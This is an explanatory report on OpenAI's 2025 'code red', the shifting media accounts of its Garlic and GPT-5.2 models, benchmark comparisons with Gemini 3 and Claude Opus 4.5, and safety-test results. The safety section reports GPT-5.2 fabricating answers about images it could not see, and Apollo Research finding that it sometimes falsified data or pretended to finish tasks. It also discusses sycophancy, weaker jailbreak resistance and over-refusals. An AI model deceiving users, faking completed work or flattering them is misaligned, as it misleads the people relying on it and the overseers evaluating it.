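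These figures bear more on how long OpenAI could afford to compete than on whose model was better. Wrede's article is also unreliable about the models. It called GPT-5 "forthcoming" four months after its release and credited DeepSeek's model to Baidu, another Chinese company.

Among business customers, OpenAI's largest rival may have been Anthropic rather than Google. Kahn and colleagues cited estimates from the investment firm Menlo Ventures that gave Anthropic 40% of that market, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. OpenAI disputed the figures and pointed out that Menlo had invested in Anthropic.

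### Who had seen the memo

Most articles about the code red relied on very few sources. The Information and The Wall Street Journal had both seen the memo, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Declares 'Code Red' Alert in Face of Increasing Google Gemini Threat*, and Bloomberg had spoken to people who knew about it. AFP's *OpenAI declares ChatGPT 'code red' over stiff competition* (2025) repeated what The Information and the Journal had published. Slashdot's *OpenAI Declares 'Code Red' As Google Catches Up In AI Race* quoted The Verge, which had cited the same two reports.

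Reports from three newsrooms with their own access are enough to establish that Altman sent the memo and roughly what was in it. But they don't confirm his claim that a new model was ahead of Gemini 3, because every outlet that printed it was repeating his description of tests that only OpenAI had seen.

### How Chen's words changed

Chen's claims grew stronger as other outlets retold them. On the podcast, he said that OpenAI had models "at the level of Gemini 3" and that their successors would be better. TBPN Digest's *OpenAI's 'Code Red' Slack memo* (2025) turned this into a claim that current models "match or exceed" Gemini 3 on benchmarks. It also called Chen the "VP of Research" and set his remarks against the alarm over the code red, although he had recorded them before Altman declared it.

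Chen's remarks about Garlic were second-hand from the start. The Information reported that the model was "performing well", "at least when compared to" Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. This could mean that Garlic beat them or only that it roughly matched them, and the report gave no scores. The next day, Deep News' *OpenAI Accelerates Development of New Model "Garlic"* (2025) reported Chen as saying that Garlic was "surpassing" both rivals. By 5 December, Storyboard18's *OpenAI pushes development of 'Garlic' AI model to challenge Google's Gemini 3* (2025) described it as "outscoring" them.

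Altman's memo may have added to the confusion. The Information's Garlic report also mentioned his claim that a new reasoning model was "ahead" of Gemini 3. The report presented that model and Garlic separately, but a hurried writer could easily have conflated them.

eWeek's *OpenAI Fast-Tracks New 'Garlic' AI Model* stayed closer to the original on performance but made a different mistake. It said OpenAI had trained Garlic on a much smaller dataset than GPT-4.5, whereas in Sun's fuller summary it was the model that was smaller.

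| Wording | Model | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| "at the level of Gemini 3" | Unnamed internal models | Chen, in a recorded interview |
| "match or exceed" | The same models | TBPN Digest's retelling |
| "performing well" | Garlic | The Information, from one person who knew of Chen's remarks |
| "ahead" | A new reasoning model | Altman, as reported by The Information |
| "surpassing" | Garlic | Deep News' retelling |
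| "outscoring" | Garlic | Storyboard18's retelling |

In public, Chen had said only that the models OpenAI was about to release matched Gemini 3. Someone who read only the later versions would have thought he had said OpenAI's next model would beat both rivals at coding and reasoning.

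## What GPT-5.2 and later models showed

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025, which let outsiders check what Chen and Altman had said about the company's unreleased models. It came in three versions: Instant for quick everyday questions, Thinking for work that needs reasoning, and Pro for the hardest problems. Most of the published scores are for Thinking.

### Scores against Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5

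OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) compared the new model only with OpenAI's earlier ones. Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*, and The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game* set it against its rivals. With Google's own launch figures added, the comparison with Gemini 3 Pro looks like this:

| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-5.2 Thinking | Gemini 3 Pro |
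|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Professional tasks from 44 occupations | 70.9% | 53.3% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Realistic software problems in four programming languages | 55.6% | 43.3% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Puzzles in which the model must infer a new rule from a few examples | 52.9% | 31.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairs to real software, in Python only | 80.0% | 76.2% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 92.4% | 91.9% |
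| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard expert questions, without tools | 34.5% | 37.5% |
| MMMU-Pro | Questions that combine images and text | 79.5% | 81% |
| Video-MMMU | Questions about what a video teaches | 85.9% | 87.6% |
| MMMLU | General knowledge in many languages | 89.6% | 91.8% |

GPT-5.2 led Gemini by wide margins on the first three tests but still trailed it slightly on the last four. Claude Opus 4.5 came closer to GPT-5.2 than Gemini did on professional work and coding, scoring 59.6% on GDPval and 52.0% on SWE-Bench Pro.

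The GDPval result got the most attention, but OpenAI created that test. Expert judges compare a model's work with a professional's, and the headline score counts ties as successes. GPT-5.2 clearly won 49.8% of the comparisons and tied another 21.1%, while GPT-5 had clearly won 35.5% and tied 3.3%. The headline score therefore rose 32.1 points, and more than half of that (17.8 points) came from ties. GPT-5.2 also had tools in ChatGPT that GPT-5 lacked.

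OpenAI also wrote the long-document test on which GPT-5.2 improved most, and only OpenAI can run its internal test of investment-banking spreadsheets. The ARC-AGI scores are easier to trust because the benchmark's organisers verified them.

OpenAI ran most of these tests at the maximum reasoning effort, which lets the model work longest before answering. GPT-5.2 had a new top setting, "xhigh", while GPT-5.1 stopped at "high", so some of the improvement may have come from extra thinking time. Ordinary users would not always get the same quality or want to wait for it. Matt Shumer, who had early access, found GPT-5.2 Thinking "very slow for most questions", even though the code red was partly meant to make ChatGPT faster.

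### Independent results

Outside testers found the models much closer. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, collected their results in *GPT-5.2 Is Frontier Only For The Frontier* (2025). The testing firm Artificial Analysis scored both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro at 73 on its overall index. In the firm's own version of GDPval, GPT-5.2 was only slightly ahead of Opus 4.5, compared with an 11-point lead in OpenAI's figures. *OpenAI’s Answer to Gemini 3* reports that the firm also found GPT-5.2 and Gemini tied on coding.

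| Independent result | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis, coding index | 62 | 62 | 60 |
| Artificial Analysis, factual reliability (AA-Omniscience) | −4 | 13 | 10 |
| Artificial Analysis, physics reasoning | 0% | 9% | 5% |
| SWE-bench Verified, as run by the benchmark's own site | 71.8% | 74.2% | 74.4% |

The factual test penalizes a wrong answer as much as it rewards a right one. GPT-5.2 scored −4, meaning it gave four more wrong answers than right ones per hundred questions. GPT-5.1 had scored higher, at 2.

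On SWE-bench Verified, the order of the models depended on who ran the test. GPT-5.2 led Gemini by almost four points in the companies' own figures but trailed it by more than two on the benchmark's site. The site ran GPT-5.2 at "high" effort instead of "xhigh", and companies often build their own software for the model to work through, which can also change a score. Combined rankings were mixed too. GPT-5.2 was slightly ahead of Opus 4.5 on Vals.ai's but behind both Opus 4.5 and Gemini on LiveBench's.

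GPT-5.2 did not put OpenAI at the top of LMArena, a goal Altman had named. *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after ‘code red’ memo* reported at the time that Gemini 3 led most LMArena categories and Opus 4.5 led in coding. Mowshowitz could not find GPT-5.2 on the main text ranking, though it had reached second place for web development.

These results support Chen's claim to have models "at the level of Gemini 3" well. The timing fits too, since Shumer had access from 25 November, within days of Chen's podcast interview. Altman's claim that an OpenAI model was "ahead" is true on only some of the tests.

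### Was GPT-5.2 the model called Garlic?

Chen's other claim, that OpenAI had rebuilt its pretraining, is harder to check because a company can also raise its scores through post-training. SemiAnalysis wrote in January 2026 that OpenAI had built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on GPT-4o's base model and had kept up with its rivals through post-training alone. Google, by contrast, had gained a great deal from pretraining and, SemiAnalysis believed, still spent relatively little computing power on post-training.

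This is why it matters whether GPT-5.2 was Garlic, the model Chen had reportedly credited with solving key pretraining problems. If it was, its scores show what OpenAI's new pretraining could do. If OpenAI built GPT-5.2 on the old base model, the scores are evidence of good post-training and have little bearing on Chen's claim.

Kahn identified GPT-5.2 as Garlic, crediting The Information. The day before the release, Altman posted a video of himself cooking with a large amount of garlic.

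Earlier reports had treated GPT-5.2 and Garlic as separate models. Sun (2025), in *OpenAI Reportedly Accelerates GPT-5.2 Release Following CEO's 'Code Red' Alert*, summarised reports on 6 December that GPT-5.2 was ready to launch, while Garlic still needed post-training and safety tests. That description does not fit a model that outside testers had been using since November. But The Information had suggested from the start that OpenAI might release a version of Garlic as GPT-5.2, and the unfinished work may have been on another version.

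The later identification is probably right, because Altman seemed to be hinting at it and it came from the outlet with the best sources on Garlic. The identification is still weak support for a claim about how OpenAI trained the model.

### Other evidence on pretraining

Aidan Clark, OpenAI's vice president of research for training, told reporters at the launch that the company had made improvements across the board, including in pretraining, but would not say what methods it had used. Better pretraining could mean a completely new base model or further training of an old one.

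GPT-5.2's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data end, also does not settle whether OpenAI trained the model from scratch. The cutoff had moved to August 2025, so OpenAI must have used recent data. But it could have done so by training an existing base model further, which costs far less than starting over.

Mowshowitz found mixed evidence on whether GPT-5.2 was closely related to GPT-5.1. Some users reported that GPT-5.2 was worse at everyday tasks such as writing practice exams, which Mowshowitz took as a sign that it was not. But on OpenAI's tests of dangerous capabilities, GPT-5.2 did no better overall than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a slightly older coding model. Mowshowitz suspected that OpenAI had tuned GPT-5.2 for common tasks without making it much more intelligent.

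The price is also a weak hint that GPT-5.2 wasn't Garlic. Chen had reportedly said that the new methods could give a smaller model the knowledge of a larger one, and smaller models are cheaper to run. Yet OpenAI charged developers 40% more per token for GPT-5.2 than for GPT-5.1. The hint is only a weak one because OpenAI said the new model was more capable, and companies don't set prices by cost alone.

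SemiAnalysis's account seems to be evidence against GPT-5.2 having a new base model, since OpenAI places it in the GPT-5 series. But SemiAnalysis also wrote that OpenAI had relied on post-training for 18 months. Counted from GPT-4o's release in May 2024, those months ended in November 2025, just before GPT-5.2 came out. SemiAnalysis expected faster progress now that OpenAI had fixed its pretraining, but did not say which model, if any, already used the new methods.

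The clearest statement came in 2026, when OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a later model called Spud as "a new base, a new pre-train" that drew on about two years of research, according to Bell's *The Pre-Training Wall and the Treadmill After It*. Bell's diagram of OpenAI's main models goes from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, which suggests that Spud was GPT-5.5. Brockman also told Kantrowitz, in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, that OpenAI had "line of sight to much better models coming this year".

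Spud makes it likely that OpenAI's work on pretraining succeeded, as Chen had said it would, but it does not show that the work had already succeeded by November 2025. Chen had reportedly told colleagues that OpenAI was using what it learned from Garlic to develop a bigger model, and Spud could have been that model. It could equally have been the first new base model since GPT-4.5 to be widely released.

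Altman's later admission about pretraining, which ThePrint's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is slowing down* also quotes, supports what the critics said about the earlier period. But he was comparing OpenAI with its own hopes, and he did not say when it had caught up.

### Did OpenAI rush the release?

Fidji Simo denied that the code red had set GPT-5.2's release date and told reporters that OpenAI had been building the model "for many months". Company executives said that customers including Notion, Box and Shopify had been testing it for several weeks, which would mean that OpenAI had finished the model before Altman's memo.

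OpenAI may still have moved the launch forward. The Verge's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 'code red' response to Google is coming next week* reported that OpenAI had planned to release the model later in December but moved the date to 9 December because of competition. The model came out on 11 December. If the original date was in December, the launch was less than three weeks early. That is a short time compared with months of development, but it might have been enough for more testing.

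Some OpenAI employees asked for a delay to improve the model, but executives overruled them, according to *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, a Wall Street Journal story by Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025). The title comes from a reprint in the Indian newspaper Mint, and the account of the dispute comes from the full text that Low reposted. The story does not say how many employees asked for a delay or whether they were worried about safety. Mowshowitz pointed out that it could describe a reckless push or just three people out of 25 asking for more time.

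Simo's account and the Journal's are compatible, because OpenAI could have had a working model for weeks and still released it sooner than some of its staff wanted.

### What the safety tests found

At the launch, Simo said OpenAI was improving on "pretty much every dimension of safety". OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document for GPT-5.2, supports this for GPT-5.2 Thinking but not for GPT-5.2 Instant. In the table below, each score is the share of answers that did not break OpenAI's rules, so higher is better. OpenAI chose difficult conversations for these tests, and failures are much rarer in ordinary use.

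| Test | Instant (5.1) | Instant (5.2) | Thinking (5.1) | Thinking (5.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 0.883 | 0.995 | 0.684 | 0.915 |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 0.945 | 0.938 | 0.785 | 0.955 |
| Self-harm | 0.925 | 0.938 | 0.937 | 0.963 |
| Harassment | 0.836 | 0.770 | 0.749 | 0.859 |
| Hate | 0.897 | 0.802 | 0.824 | 0.923 |
| Resistance to jailbreaks | 0.976 | 0.878 | 0.959 | 0.975 |

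GPT-5.2 Thinking's failure rate on mental health fell from 31.6% to 8.5%, and the model matched or beat GPT-5.1 Thinking in all 11 categories of prohibited content that OpenAI tested. GPT-5.2 Instant got worse in five of the 11. Its score on emotional reliance dropped by less than one percentage point, which may be noise, but its scores on hate and harassment dropped much more.

Instant also became easier to jailbreak, so users could more often trick it into giving answers it should refuse. OpenAI blamed some of the failures on grading errors and said the rest seemed to reflect a real decline in how Instant handled some illicit requests. It released Instant with this known weakness and promised to investigate it for future updates.

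Tests for deception also gave mixed results. OpenAI counts a response as deceptive if it misrepresents the model's actions or reasoning, for example by inventing a citation. In samples of real ChatGPT traffic, the rate fell from 7.7% for GPT-5.1 Thinking to 1.6% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. But when OpenAI removed images and still asked about them, requiring a strict format such as a single whole number, GPT-5.2 invented an answer 88.8% of the time, up from 34.3%. OpenAI said the model had put following the format ahead of admitting that it could not see an image. With looser instructions, the rate was still 54%.

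Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for scheming, found GPT-5.2 Thinking broadly similar to other recent models. The model sometimes falsified data or pretended to have finished a task, but it did not engage in sabotage.

None of this shows that OpenAI skipped its usual checks. Mowshowitz saw no sign of recklessness in this release but was more worried about the pace. GPT-5.2 had come out only about a month after GPT-5.1, and Mowshowitz doubted that OpenAI could give every model proper safety attention if it released one each month.

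### Whether the code red's aims conflicted with safety

Critics of the code red were most concerned about Altman's plan to use more "user signals". Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets* argued that OpenAI was trying to increase engagement even if its models became more sycophantic. The Journal reported that some employees working on GPT-4o had warned that relying too heavily on these signals could make the model unsafe.

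The warning was serious because some people had become delusional or manic during long conversations with GPT-4o, and families had sued OpenAI. How far the chatbot caused these episodes is still disputed. Altman's memo also called for more personalisation, which lets ChatGPT draw on earlier conversations and copy a user's tone. Some doctors and victims' advocates told the Journal that personalisation, too, may have made some users' problems worse.

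OpenAI replied that it balances user feedback with expert review and safety testing. Early evidence on GPT-5.2 supported OpenAI. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, ranked GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 as the least sycophantic of the models he compared, ahead of GPT-5.1 and well ahead of Gemini 3 Pro. He was still testing GPT-5.2 on very long conversations. Many users complained that GPT-5.2 was cold and argumentative. This could push OpenAI back towards a more agreeable model, and Mowshowitz thought the low sycophancy would be hard to sustain.

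The memo's aim of reducing over-refusals involves a similar trade-off, since a model that refuses fewer harmless requests may also comply with more harmful ones. OpenAI still listed over-refusals as a known issue when it released GPT-5.2. Instant had begun to refuse fewer requests for sexual text, and Mowshowitz linked this to its weaker resistance to jailbreaks. In its explanation, OpenAI pointed to illicit requests instead. Thinking had become more cautious in at least one area, scoring lower on a test of laboratory knowledge relevant to biological weapons because it refused more of the questions.

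### The end of the code red and the models of 2026

Altman had promised better images, more speed and a better personality in the January release that would end the code red. OpenAI released the image generator early, on 16 December. Particle.news' *OpenAI Winds Down Latest 'Code Red' After Gemini 3* soon reported that the alert was winding down and that Altman expected to declare a code red once or twice a year.

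The rest of the plan fell behind schedule. On 6 February, Altman told staff that an updated chat model was still a few days away, according to Business Today (2026). By then, OpenAI had released GPT-5.3 Codex, a version for coding, as The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is growing again, plans new model this week* reported. Altman also said that ChatGPT was again growing by more than 10% a month. The code red probably ended in late January or February, though OpenAI does not seem to have announced an exact date.

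Both companies have since replaced the models they were competing with at the time. OpenAI introduced Astra in September 2026, and Brockman discussed it in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. As of December 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 are among the strongest public models, along with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

Anthropic, rather than Google, became the rival OpenAI most needed to catch in business. In August, eWeek, citing TIME, reported annualised revenue of more than $65 billion for Anthropic and about $40 billion for OpenAI.
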